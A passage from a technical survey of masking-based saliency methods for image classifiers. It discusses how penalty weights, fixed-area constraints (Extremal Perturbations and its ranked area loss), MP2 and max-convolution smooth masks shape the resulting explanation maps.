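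*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* sweeps the smoothness weight, though in a different method, a preservation search that replaces the hidden pixels with those of a random training picture instead of blurring them. The sweep covers four smoothness weights on 1,600 CIFAR-10 pictures, with the area weight fixed at 0.001. The paper measures completeness, which is high when the masked pictures retain the probability that the classifier gave to a label, and soundness, which is high when the search cannot find a convincing mask for a label to which the classifier gives a low probability. Both range from 0 to 1, and each picture gets the worse of its results for the classifier's two most probable labels.

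| Smoothness weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Soundness | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

A weight of 0.001 made almost no difference. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered completeness by about a sixth and tripled soundness. Soundness rose less over the same range, from 0.10 to 0.19, when the scoring counted only pictures with 20% to 60% of their pixels kept.

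One of the paper's examples illustrates the concern about soundness. The classifier gave a picture a probability of at least 0.99 of showing a bird and at most 0.00001 of showing a frog. A search for a "frog" mask with the smoothness penalty on produced masked pictures whose average "frog" probability was about 0.71. If a search can do this for a wrong label, a high score for the right label is weaker evidence that the mask has found the real reason for the classifier's prediction.

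The best smoothness weight also depends on which score is used. On Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten categories, lowering the weight from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the insertion score from 0.74 to 0.80 but cut soundness from 0.84 to 0.65. The 2017 method scored 0.60 for soundness on the same photographs, below the 0.69 of a random map. That result comes from the third-party PyTorch code, whose looser penalties may partly explain the low score.

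A large smoothness penalty (λ2) can move the highlighted region as well as smooth its edges. In a test on one photograph, *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) found that a strong penalty squeezed the region into a single spot in a corner of the image. The paper's explanation is that a soft-edged spot centred on a corner has three quarters of its slope outside the picture, where the penalty doesn't count it.

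Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tuned the area and smoothness weights for a neural network that produces masks in a single pass. In tests with one objective at a time, they sampled combinations of five area weights from 1 to 30 and six smoothness weights from 0 to 0.05, and kept the combination with the lowest localisation error. The best area weight ranged from 5 to 15. The best smoothness weight ranged from 0 to 0.05, the full range tested, depending on the objective and on whether the classifier kept training alongside the mask network.

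When Phang and colleagues combined the preservation and deletion objectives, they found that giving each its own area weight helped a lot. In most cases the best weights were 10 or 15 for deletion and 1 for preservation, so a single λ1 would have been a poor compromise. But they report scores only for the best combinations, so readers can't tell how much worse the others were.

Tuning also complicates comparisons between methods. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) fills the hidden region with content from a generative model instead of blurring it. To compare this method fairly with the 2017 one, the paper gave both an area weight of 0.001. The I-GOS experiment suggests that this may not be fair, because the same weight can work well for one search and poorly for another.

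These studies do not report the effect of λ1 alone. Qi and colleagues scaled it together with λ2, Phang and colleagues reported only the best settings, and the CIFAR-10 sweep held it constant. The experiments do support the conclusions that the smoothness weight strongly affects whether a mask can be trusted and that good values for both weights differ between methods.

### MP2: stopping at chance instead of charging for area

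*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) removes the smoothness weight from the formula. Its mask selects wavelet coefficients, which are numbers that describe a picture's details at several scales and positions. A picture rebuilt from few of these coefficients is already smooth apart from its main edges. The remaining weight controls how many coefficients the mask keeps.

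In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) use a deletion search they call MP2. It has the same blur radius of 10 and the same 28 × 28 grid as the 2017 search, but omits the area penalty, the smoothness penalty, the random shifts and the fixed number of steps. They argue that the two penalties strongly bias the mask.

MP2 starts with the whole photograph sharp. At each step it computes how strongly the score responds to each cell of the mask and fully blurs the two cells with the strongest response. It repeats this until the class probability falls to chance, which is 0.001 for the 1,000 ImageNet categories and 0.003 for the 365 scene categories of Places365.

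MP2's mask grows by two cells per step, so a photograph that needs 50 steps gets a mask of 100 cells, or 13% of the picture. MP2 fixes the final score in advance, so the area depends on how much redundant evidence the photograph contains and how easily the classifier loses it, but also on the threshold, the blur and the order in which the search picks cells. The method never checks whether an early cell has become unnecessary.

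The threshold is a problem when blur cannot lower the score enough to reach it. Agarwal and Nguyen found that ResNet-50's average confidence in the correct class was still 0.3198 when they fully blurred their 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Since confidence cannot exceed 1, at least about 32% of the photographs must stay above 0.001 under full blur. For some of these, the search may still find a partial mask that reaches chance. For the rest, it continues until it has blurred everything, and the map does not show which part mattered. The 2017 starting circle avoids this because its 99% target is relative to the effect of full blurring.

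MP2 nevertheless did better than the method it simplifies. The table shows results for both and for MP2-G, a version that uses an inpainting network to fill the hidden region with plausible content based on the surroundings. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion score, ImageNet | Deletion score, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 29.35% | 0.1654 | 0.2014 |
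| MP2 | 24.4% | 0.1530 | 0.1980 |
| MP2-G | 24.03% | 0.1311 | 0.1871 |
| Random map | – | 0.2083 | 0.2151 |

Most of the improvement in localisation came from the new search, and inpainting added less than half a percentage point. On Places365, by contrast, MP2's deletion score was only slightly better than the 2017 method's, and neither score was far below a random map's. Agarwal and Nguyen started the 2017 method from random values instead of the circle, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

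The deletion metric also favours methods that search for masks by deletion. Qi and colleagues point out that an adversarial mask can score well on deletion and that insertion is the better check for such masks, but Agarwal and Nguyen do not report insertion. Agarwal and Nguyen took MP2's rule for choosing cells from an algorithm designed to fool classifiers. MP2 has neither a smoothness penalty nor random shifts to discourage artefacts, which leaves the coarse grid as its main safeguard.

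The size of that grid is still a free choice, and it changes the maps a lot. Agarwal and Nguyen ran MP2 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with grids of 28, 56 and 112 cells per side. The average structural similarity between the resulting maps was 0.476, and the rank correlation was 0.522. Inpainting raised the rank correlation to 0.698 but left the structural similarity almost unchanged, at 0.479. Part of the difference may come from the step size of two cells, which covers 0.26% of the picture on the coarsest grid and 0.016% on the finest.

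## Extremal Perturbations (2019): a fixed area in place of the area weight

Agarwal and Nguyen's MP2 search stops at a set score, however large the area must grow to reach it. In the same year, Fong and colleagues instead fixed the area and searched for the mask with the highest score. They objected that the penalised total mixes unlike quantities and that its balance is "difficult to control numerically", which obscures what the result means. Extremal Perturbations therefore removes the size and smoothness terms from the total and maximises only the score.

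### One problem for each area

The user chooses an area a, such as 10% of the photograph. The search then solves this problem:

maximise over m:  Φ(m ⊗ x),  subject to A(m) = a and m in M

A(m) is again the mask's average value, and M is a fixed family of smooth masks that replaces the smoothness penalty. The solution is the extremal perturbation for area a. When a is 10%, this mask keeps sharp the tenth of the photograph that gives the highest "truck" score when the rest is blurred.

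Fong and colleagues also define a deletion version and a hybrid version. The hybrid maximises the score when only the region is sharp minus the score when only the region is blurred.

Fixing the area makes masks comparable. If two masks each keep 10% of the same photograph, with the same blur and smoothness rule, the one with the higher score is better, whichever method found it.

### Areas that no weight can reach

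In the truck example near the start, no value of λ selected the 5% area. The same can happen with other scores. Suppose a classifier recognises a bicycle only when both wheels are sharp, so that small masks score poorly and the score jumps once the mask is large enough for both. The table gives invented best scores at six areas, followed by the totals after subtracting λ times the area.

| Area kept | Best score | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 4 |
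|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.885 | 0.81 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.55 | −0.65 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.00 | −3.00 |

The penalised search returns the whole picture at λ = 0.05, a 40% mask at 0.3, a 30% mask at 1 and an empty mask at 4. The result changes when λ crosses the rate at which extra area raises the score. Going from an empty mask to 30% raises the score by 0.90 for 0.30 of area, a rate of 3, so the search returns an empty mask when λ is above 3. The rate is 0.5 from 30% to 40% and about 0.083 from 40% to the whole picture. The search therefore returns 30% for λ between 0.5 and 3, 40% between 0.083 and 0.5, and the whole picture below that.

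No value of λ makes the 10% or 20% mask optimal. The 10% mask beats the empty one only when λ is below 2 and beats the 30% one only when λ is above 3.5. The 20% mask would need λ to be both below 2 and above 5. A search with a fixed area returns either mask when that area is specified.

A graph of score against area, with one point per mask, shows why. Masks with equal totals lie on a line of slope λ, and the mask with the highest total is the last one the line touches as it moves up. This last point is always on the upper concave hull, which is the shape of a string stretched over the top of the points. In the example, the hull passes through the points at 0%, 30%, 40% and 100%. The 10% and 20% masks score 0.20 and 0.40, below the hull's heights of 0.30 and 0.60 at those areas.

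Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, call it well known that weighted sums of minimized objectives reach every part of a trade-off curve only when the curve is convex. They also explain why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced solutions even on a convex curve. In the bicycle example, 24 of the 40 weights from 0.1 to 4.0 in steps of 0.1 give the 30% mask, ten give an empty mask, four give the 40% mask, and two produce ties. None gives a mask covering the whole picture. Someone who tried a few dozen weights and kept getting the 30% mask might conclude that the explanation was very stable, but the mask repeats because the curve has a sharp corner there.

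Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that the penalised search is "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true solution of some constrained problem. Suppose mask m has the highest total for some λ. Any other mask that keeps no more area than m has a penalty no larger than m's, so if its score were higher, its total would be higher too, which contradicts the choice of m. The 30% mask that the search finds at λ = 1 is therefore the best 30% mask. With a smoothness penalty as well, the same reasoning shows that m has the highest score among all masks that are no larger and no rougher than it is.

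So a penalised mask is optimal for its own size and roughness if the search found the maximum. This weakens the complaint that masks made with different weights have no clear basis for comparison, since anyone can measure a mask's area afterwards. But the user cannot choose the area beforehand, and some areas cannot be reached with any choice of weights. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, warned that for many practical problems suitable weights do not exist.

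They also interpreted points on the hull as averages that a random choice between solutions can achieve. On average, showing the 30% mask one time in three and an empty mask otherwise keeps 10% of the bicycle and scores 0.30, which is higher than the score of the best single 10% mask. Such a mixture can make sense for a company that divides a budget among many similar projects, but a doctor looking at one scan has no use for a mask that is empty two times out of three.

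How often this happens with real photographs depends on the classifier and the picture. If the score rises steeply over the first few percent of area and then levels off, the curve is concave and varying the area weight can reach every mask area. Gaps should appear when parts of the image raise the score only in combination, as with the two wheels.

### Finding the weight for a chosen area

Even where a suitable λ exists, finding it takes trial and error. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should use constraints instead of fixed penalties when a requirement must be met. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Starting from one penalty weight that was too small and one that was too large, they needed seven training runs to get within a percentage point of the target.

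In another experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights covering six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50% (54% at a weight of 1), and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer sweep might find a weight between 1 and 2.15 that works. A method that adjusts its own weight during training hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the nearest penalty weight.

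The λ that gives a 10% mask differs between photographs, so each one would need its own seven attempts. Seven attempts are manageable for a single photograph, because a mask search takes far less time than training a network.

Adjusting λ automatically during the search doesn't fix the plain area penalty. Suppose the target for the bicycle is 10%. When λ is above 3, the search returns an empty mask, so the program lowers λ. Once λ falls below 3, the search returns a 30% mask, so the program raises λ again. The weight hovers around 3 and the mask never settles. Ramirez and colleagues found the same difficulty in a one-variable problem, minimising cos(x) while keeping sin(x) below a limit. No fixed weight gave the right answer, and the simplest self-adjusting weight failed to converge. Damped updates, which are equivalent to adding a penalty for violating the limit, solved the problem.

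Their argument supports Extremal Perturbations only in part, because they recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold. The area of a saliency mask looks more like a preference than a strict requirement. People want the region to be small, and how small depends on what they will use it for. The better reason for fixing the area is that a reader can understand a caption such as "the best 10% of the picture" and check it by counting pixels, but can do neither with "λ = 0.0001".

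### When the score changes its scale

Multiplying every score in the bicycle example by ten has the same effect on the penalised search as dividing λ by ten. With λ = 1, the search used to return 30% of the picture. It now returns 40%, which has a total of 9.1 against 8.7 for 30%. With λ = 4, the search used to return nothing and now also returns 40%. The best mask at a fixed area of 10% stays the same, because multiplying all the scores by ten does not change which is highest.

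The same holds for any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores, such as taking the logarithm of a probability. This makes a fixed area much easier to reuse across networks, because raw scores from two classifiers can differ in scale for reasons that don't matter to an explanation, while an area of 10% means the same for both.

Even with the area fixed, the best mask can depend on whether the method maximises a raw score or a softmax probability. Suppose a classifier has only two categories, and two masks have equal area. With the first mask, the classifier's raw scores are 8 for "truck" and 7 for "bus"; with the second, they are 7 and 2. The first mask has the higher raw score for "truck", but the second has the higher softmax probability, 0.99 against 0.73. Fong and colleagues maximise the raw score, whereas the 2017 method minimised a softmax score, so the two methods differ in more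 than how they treat area.

### A mask for every area, whether or not it means anything

Fixing the area always produces a mask of that size. In the bicycle example, the best 10% mask shows part of one wheel and scores 0.20. This mask is the correct solution for that area, but it is little help in understanding how the classifier recognises bicycles. The penalised search skips that area and goes straight to a region with a high score, which is arguably useful here.

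The difference is sharper when the picture contains nothing relevant, as when a user looks for evidence of "frog" in a photograph of a bird. If no region raises the frog score much, a penalised search with a reasonable λ returns an empty mask, which tells the user that it found little evidence, while a search fixed at 10% still returns a tenth of the photograph. The user can tell that this region is worthless only by comparing its score with that of the fully blurred picture. Even a high score isn't conclusive, since a search can sometimes find a mask that scores highly for "frog" in a picture of a bird.

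An area that is too large causes a less obvious problem. If 5% of a photograph is enough for nearly the full score and the user asks for 20%, the mask still has to keep another 15%. Many placements may give almost the same score, so tiny score differences, the starting mask or the smoothness rule may decide where the surplus goes. On a saliency map, the surplus looks just like the part that matters. Users usually respond by computing masks at several areas and comparing them, but they still have to choose which areas to try and how to pick among them.

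### The ranked area loss

Like the 2017 method, Extremal Perturbations lets mask values range from 0 to 1, so fixing their average at 20% does not ensure that the mask selects a region. A mask with the value 0.2 at every pixel has the right average, but it only blurs the whole photograph slightly less than the maximum. The values must therefore also be close to 0 or 1.

One way to fix the mask's area is to count the pixels whose values are close to 1 and penalise any difference from the target count. The count changes in jumps, so it gives the search no gradient, and a softened count needs an extra setting for how close to 1 is close enough. Fong and colleagues rejected this option for that reason. They also rejected an earlier loss from image segmentation because it did not encourage binary masks.

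Their own solution is the ranked area loss. The program lists all the mask values and sorts them from smallest to largest. It then builds a target list of the same length, in which the first (1 − a) share of the entries are zeros and the remaining share, a, are ones. It subtracts one list from the other entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up:

R_a(m) = Σ (sorted mask value − target value)²

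The table shows this for ten pixels and an area of 20%, so the target is eight zeros followed by two ones. The first mask has the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 somewhere in the picture and zeros elsewhere. The second has 0.2 at every pixel.

| Place in sorted order | Target | First mask | Squared difference | Uniform mask | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 each |
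| 7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Sum | | | 0.22 | | 1.60 |

The uniform mask has the right total area, while the first mask's area is slightly too small, at 18%. A loss based only on total area would be lower for the uniform mask, but the ranked loss is about seven times as high for it as for the first mask.

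Sorting pairs the largest mask values with the ones, which gives the smallest possible squared distance. R_a(m) is therefore the squared distance from the mask to the nearest mask of zeros and ones that has exactly the required number of ones. The loss is zero only for such a mask. If a mask consists of zeros and ones, each pixel above or below the required number of ones adds exactly 1 to the loss.

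The search also uses the gradient to decide how to change each pixel. For each value in the sorted list, the gradient is twice the difference between the value and its target. In the first mask, the pixel with 0.6 has a gradient of −0.8, so the search raises it, and the pixel with 0.2 has a gradient of 0.4, so the search lowers it. One step of size 0.1 changes the four values to 0.08, 0.16, 0.68 and 0.92, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.14.

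Sorting does not break this chain, even though a pixel's place in the list is a whole number and has no gradient. The sorting routine returns the sorted values and a record of where each came from. The gradient passes through the values, and the program uses the record to return each gradient to the right pixel. If the pixel with value 0.6 was fourth in the picture and ninth in the sorted list, the gradient for ninth place goes to the fourth pixel. The supplement by Fong and colleagues gives the few lines of code for this.

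The area loss raises the mask values that are currently highest and lowers the rest, regardless of which pixels they belong to. With ten pixels and a target area of two pixels, the second-highest value rises and the third-highest falls, even if they differ by only 0.01. The score therefore has to move the right pixels to the top before the ranking becomes fixed. If the mask starts with equal values, the sorting routine's rule for ties determines which two pixels rise, unless the score separates them first.

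Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, give some evidence that the loss produces nearly binary masks. They apply it to time series, such as a hospital patient's readings over 48 hours, with one mask value for each measurement at each time. They measure a mask's ambiguity with an entropy that is zero when every value is 0 or 1 and largest when every value is 0.5.

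In one test, Crabbé and van der Schaar built an artificial predictor that used only five of 50 features, during half of the time steps, so they knew which inputs mattered. Over those inputs, the ranked-loss masks had an entropy of 0.7, while the maps from four other methods had entropies between 11.0 and 12.6. Those methods produce graded scores, which Crabbé and van der Schaar rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so there was no reason to expect binary maps from them. Still, the ranked-loss masks were as sharp as the formula suggests they should be.

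A later variant, *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), sets a minimum and a maximum area instead of a fixed one, so masks for different pictures can differ in size. For a ten-pixel picture with limits of 10% and 30%, the loss term for these limits penalizes the largest mask value if it is below 1 and the seven smallest if they are above 0, with no penalty on the two in between. The method still uses ordinary area terms in the loss to determine a mask's size within the limits, so part of the old trade-off between score and size remains.

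### The weight that comes back

To use the ranked loss, Fong and colleagues add it to the score, and the search becomes:

maximise over m in M:  Φ(m ⊗ x) − λ · R_a(m)

The fixed-area method still has a weight λ, which Fong and colleagues set "to be as large as numerics allow". The mask should then meet the area constraint almost exactly, and λ should have little effect on which mask the search finds. This is their answer to the concern, which they raise themselves, that one tuned weight has merely replaced another. They compare the approach to a logarithmic barrier, a standard device that keeps a search inside its allowed region. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the method removes all tunable hyperparameters from the optimisation.

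The argument is sound for masks made of zeros and ones. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the version that Fong and colleagues released, averages the squared differences over the pixels instead of adding them up. For a binary mask, this average equals the gap between the mask's area and the target area. In the bicycle example, with a target of 10%, the 30% mask therefore has a penalty of 0.2 × λ and the 10% mask has none.

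At λ = 3 the 30% mask still scores higher than the 10% mask, with 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 against 0.20. At λ = 4 its score drops to 0.10, and the 10% mask scores higher, as it does at every λ above 3.5. The threshold is highest for a target of 20%, where it is 5, the steepest rise anywhere on the bicycle's curve. Once λ exceeds 5, the search returns a mask of the requested area for every target, and raising λ further has no effect.

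An ordinary area penalty never reaches such a plateau with a useful mask, because it penalises every pixel in the mask and a larger λ always favours a smaller one, whereas the ranked loss penalises only deviation from the target area. Ramirez and colleagues make the same distinction when they exempt from their criticism the classical methods that penalise constraint violations.

*Constrained domain adaptation for Image segmentation* (2019), which uses a penalty of this type, notes that it does not guarantee that the result will satisfy the constraint. The comparison with a logarithmic barrier therefore slightly overstates how strictly such penalties enforce a constraint. A barrier becomes infinite at the edge of the allowed region, so a search that starts inside cannot leave, whereas a squared distance is finite everywhere, so at any finite weight a large enough gain in score can outweigh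 it.

How large λ must be depends on the scale of the score. If every score is ten times larger, the bicycle's threshold rises from 5 to 50. Fong and colleagues start with λ = 300 for photographs and raise it during the search. With the averaged loss, keeping an extra 1% of the picture at λ = 300 adds a penalty of 3 units of raw score. Suppose the score for some photograph climbs by 20 units over its best 5%, or 4 units for each 1%. The starting weight would then be too small to keep a very small mask at its target area, but four times that weight would be enough. The score's scale therefore matters only for whether λ exceeds the threshold.

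The argument has a gap because every mask in M has soft edges, and the intermediate values along an edge can never match a target made only of zeros and ones. Fong and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement. They describe the mismatch as a benefit, since a shorter boundary leaves a smaller mismatch and the loss is therefore lower for compact masks.

That makes the ranked loss partly a smoothness penalty, with its strength set by λ. If a mask fades evenly from 1 to 0 over 20 pixels, each pixel of boundary length adds about 1.7 to the loss before averaging. On a 224 by 224 image, a single disc covering 10% of the area has a boundary of about 250 pixels, and five smaller discs with the same total area have about 560. With the averaged loss and λ = 300, the unavoidable penalty is about 2.5 units of raw score for the single disc and 5.6 for the five.

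The search will therefore choose five separate regions over one only if they raise the score by at least 3 units. At λ = 1,200, they have to raise it by at least 12. If λ kept growing, the search would eventually choose the most compact shape of the right size and use the score only to decide where to put it. Making the weight "as large as numerics allow" thus favors compact masks.

The preference was not overwhelming at the settings Fong and colleagues used. They report that their masks, unlike the 2017 masks, pick out several separate objects of the same class in one photograph.

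λ can also matter because it affects the path the search takes. For two pixels to swap places, one must fall from 1 to 0 while the other rises from 0 to 1. Halfway through, both are at 0.5 and together add 0.5 to the summed loss. The higher λ is, the more the score must improve to outweigh this penalty. If λ is very large from the first step, the pixels with the highest values early on stay highest, and the search returns a mask of the right size whose location barely depends on the score.

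The ten-pixel example shows the upper limit that "numerics" set on λ. With steps of size 0.1 and λ = 1, each step shrinks every gap between a value and its target by a fifth. At λ = 10, each step would carry the value past its target to the same distance on the other side, and at larger λ the gaps would grow.

Researchers deal with both problems by starting the weight low and raising it. When Fong and colleagues select channels inside GoogLeNet instead of pixels, the weight rises from 0 to 1,500. In one way, selecting channels is the cleanest use of the loss, because a list of 528 channels has no edges to smooth and the mask can match its target exactly.

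In the first of the two stages that Crabbé and van der Schaar describe, the prediction error dominates and the values of the important inputs rise. In the second, the growing weight pulls every value towards 0 or 1. Their weight ends at 1,000 in one experiment and at 10 in another. Some difference is expected because the two tasks measure error differently, but a gap this large shows that someone still had to choose the weight for each task.

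There is very little evidence on how much the final mask changes with λ. Fong and colleagues report no experiment that varies it. Their supplement plots the sorted mask values moving towards the target during a search at 20% area. The plot supports the claim that the mask nearly meets the area constraint, but it doesn't show that a search with a different weight would have ended on the same region.

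*Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* (2019) ran such a test on the older penalised masks. It applied them to brain scans, varied both penalty weights and both exponents one at a time, and compared the masks region by region. Masks for neighbouring values of either weight had similarities above 0.90, while masks for different patients had a similarity of only about 0.80, so moving a weight to a neighbouring value changed the mask less than changing the patient did. This is a mild test, since neighbouring values are close together, but it directly tests the assumption behind the large-weight argument.

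There seems to be no published equivalent for the ranked loss, though running one would take little compute. One could fix the area at 10%, repeat the search on a few hundred photographs with the weight at a third, three times and ten times its usual value, and record the area each mask reaches and how far the masks overlap. If the edge calculation above is right, photographs with one clear object should give nearly the same mask at every weight, and those with evidence in several places should give fewer and rounder regions as the weight grows.

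## Smooth masks built by max-convolution

The ranked area loss replaces the 2017 formula's area penalty. Extremal Perturbations also removes the formula's smoothness penalty by searching only among smooth masks. The search adjusts a coarse grid of numbers rather than the mask's pixels, and a fixed function turns the grid into a mask that is smooth whatever the numbers are. The family M of allowed masks contains every mask this function can produce.

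Each parameter in the grid is a number between 0 and 1 that corresponds to a point in the photograph. It also affects the pixels around that point, more weakly with distance. The kernel k gives the strength of this effect at each distance and equals 1 at the point itself. Several parameters usually affect the same pixel, so the formula needs a rule for combining them.

### Why an average does not work

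The standard way to build a smooth mask is convolution, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the parameters around it. For example, with a single row of pixels and a kernel of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the weights add up to 2, so the weighted sum is divided by 2. If one parameter is 1 and the rest are 0, the mask's highest value is only 0.5.

Max-convolution takes the largest kernel-weighted value instead of the average:

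m(u) = maximum over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v)

Here m̄(v) is the parameter at point v and m(u) is the resulting mask value at pixel u. The table compares the two rules, leaving out the zeros on either side.

| Parameters equal to 1 | Average | Max-convolution |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Two neighbours | 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Three neighbours | 0.25, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 |

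An average reaches 1 only where every parameter under the kernel is 1. The kernel in Facebook's released code covers 81 parameters around each pixel, and a single parameter at 1 would raise the average to only about 0.03. This conflicts with the ranked area loss, which pushes the mask towards zeros and ones. A small region could never reach 1, so the search would have to enlarge it or leave it mostly blurred.

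Max-convolution and averaging both produce smooth masks. Fong and colleagues note that an ordinary average also changes no faster than its kernel. But they want the mask to be close to binary as well, which averaging does not provide.

Adding the contributions without dividing would give 0.5, 1, 0.5 for one parameter, but two neighbours would add up to 1.5. The code offers this as an option, capping values at 1, but uses a form of max-convolution by default.

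### The lemma and its proof

Fong and colleagues prove two properties of max-convolution for a kernel that equals 1 at its centre. First, the mask is at least as large as the parameter at the same point and never exceeds 1, so a parameter of 1 always gives a mask value of 1. Second, if the kernel changes by at most K per pixel of distance, so does the mask.

The supplement contains a short proof. The maximum at pixel u is at least the parameter at u, because it includes that parameter with weight 1. The maximum is also at most 1, because every candidate is a product of two numbers that are at most 1.

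For the bound on the rate of change, take two pixels u and u′, with the mask at least as high at u. Some parameter v gives u its value, so m(u) = k(u − v) · m̄(v). The same parameter is also a candidate at u′, so m(u′) is at least k(u′ − v) · m̄(v). Subtracting gives

m(u) − m(u′) ≤ m̄(v) · [k(u − v) − k(u′ − v)] ≤ K · (distance from u to u′)

The last step holds because m̄(v) is at most 1 and the kernel changes by at most K per pixel.

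In the example above, K is 0.5, so neighbouring mask values can't differ by more than 0.5, whatever the parameters. The kernel in the released code changes by at most about 0.058 per pixel, so a mask built with the exact maximum needs at least 17 pixels to go from 1 to 0. A penalty can't guarantee a limit like this, because a large enough gain in score can outweigh it.

### From a maximum to a smooth maximum

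The exact maximum makes the search harder. Each pixel takes its value from one parameter, so only that parameter receives a gradient from the pixel, and the others get no signal about whether raising them would help. Fong and colleagues therefore use a smooth maximum with a temperature T:

smax f = Σ f(v) · exp(f(v)/T) / Σ exp(f(v)/T)

Here f(v) is the kernel-weighted value k(u − v) · m̄(v). The result is a weighted average in which larger values have much larger weights. At very high temperatures the weights are nearly equal, so the result is close to the plain mean. At very low temperatures the largest value has almost all the weight, so the result is close to the maximum.

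The search uses a temperature T of about 1/20. In the published paper, Fong and colleagues illustrate the effect of temperature with values of 3, 1/3 and 1/30. The table shows the result of all four temperatures for a pixel within reach of 81 parameters, only one of which contributes.

| The one non-zero value | Mean | T = 3 | T = 1/3 | T = 1/20 | T = 1/30 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
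| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.250 | 0.297 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.201 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |

At T = 1/20, the smooth maximum leaves strong values almost unchanged and nearly removes weak ones. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.498, but 0.1 becomes 0.008. This helps make the mask binary by suppressing faint contributions from distant parameters.

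The max-convolution also affects the search, which starts with every parameter at 1. About seven parameters lie within the flat central part of the kernel around any pixel, and they share most of that pixel's gradient. Where all 81 parameters around a pixel have fallen to 0, each receives only 1/81 of the gradient, whereas a lone parameter at 1 receives nearly all of it. Regions that the search has set to 0 are therefore slow to recover, so the early steps have more influence over the final mask.

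The lemma covers the exact maximum, and the smooth maximum satisfies it only approximately. An isolated parameter of 0.1 gives a mask value well below 0.1, which breaks the lower bound. The bound on the rate of change also fails. With the kernel and temperature in the code, the mask value around a single active parameter falls by up to 0.075 per pixel, about 30% faster than the kernel itself. The edge still takes roughly 20 pixels to fade out, so the masks remain smooth in practice.

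### The discs that make up a mask

In Facebook's code, the kernel equals 1 up to 10.5 pixels from its centre and then falls off as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10.5 pixels. It is 0.95 at a distance of 14 pixels, 0.61 at 21 and 0.25 at 28. The kernel size in the code is 21 pixels, a radius that the user can set.

Fong and colleagues print a slightly different formula, exp(max{0, z − 1}²/4), where z is the distance. It is missing a minus sign, so the kernel would grow with distance instead of decaying as they describe. With the sign restored and the flat part scaled to 10.5 pixels, their kernel would be 0.78 at 21 pixels, compared with 0.61 in the code. The discs in the paper and the code therefore have the same general shape but different edges.

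The parameters are 7 pixels apart, which makes a 32 by 32 grid for a 224 by 224 photograph. To build the mask, the program copies each parameter to the pixels it can affect, multiplies each copy by the kernel value for its distance, and takes the smooth maximum at each pixel. A single parameter at 1 produces a soft-edged disc, and every region the mask selects is a union of such discs. Neighbouring discs overlap heavily, so a row of active parameters produces a solid bar with rounded ends, and a filled patch of the grid produces a solid blob.

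The smallest region with a fully sharp centre is therefore one disc, which is about 46 pixels across where its value drops to one half, or a fifth of the width of the photograph. If a classifier recognises a pole 10 pixels wide, a mask that keeps the pole sharp must also keep about 18 pixels on either side at half strength or more. The user can't tell from the mask whether the classifier needed those strips.

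The minimum size applies only to selected regions. The gap between two discs can be narrow, although the mask then doesn't reach 0 inside it. In a deletion search, the code blurs the selected region, so the minimum size applies to the blurred patch.

### Small areas and large discs

A hard-edged disc with a radius of 21 pixels covers 1,385 pixels, or 2.8% of a 224 by 224 photograph. The smooth disc is larger because the kernel extends beyond 21 pixels. Its mask values add up to the equivalent of about 1,680 pixels, or 3.3% of the photograph. Only 346 of its pixels, or 0.7% of the photograph, have a value of exactly 1.

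One disc is therefore too big for a target of 2.5%, and a target of 5% has room for one and a half. The released code allows a larger mask because it adds a margin around the photograph and applies the area loss to the whole mask, including the margin. For a 224 by 224 photograph, the full mask is 260 by 260 pixels, so a target of 2.5% means 1,690 pixels instead of 1,254. The table gives the number of separate discs that fit with and without the margin.

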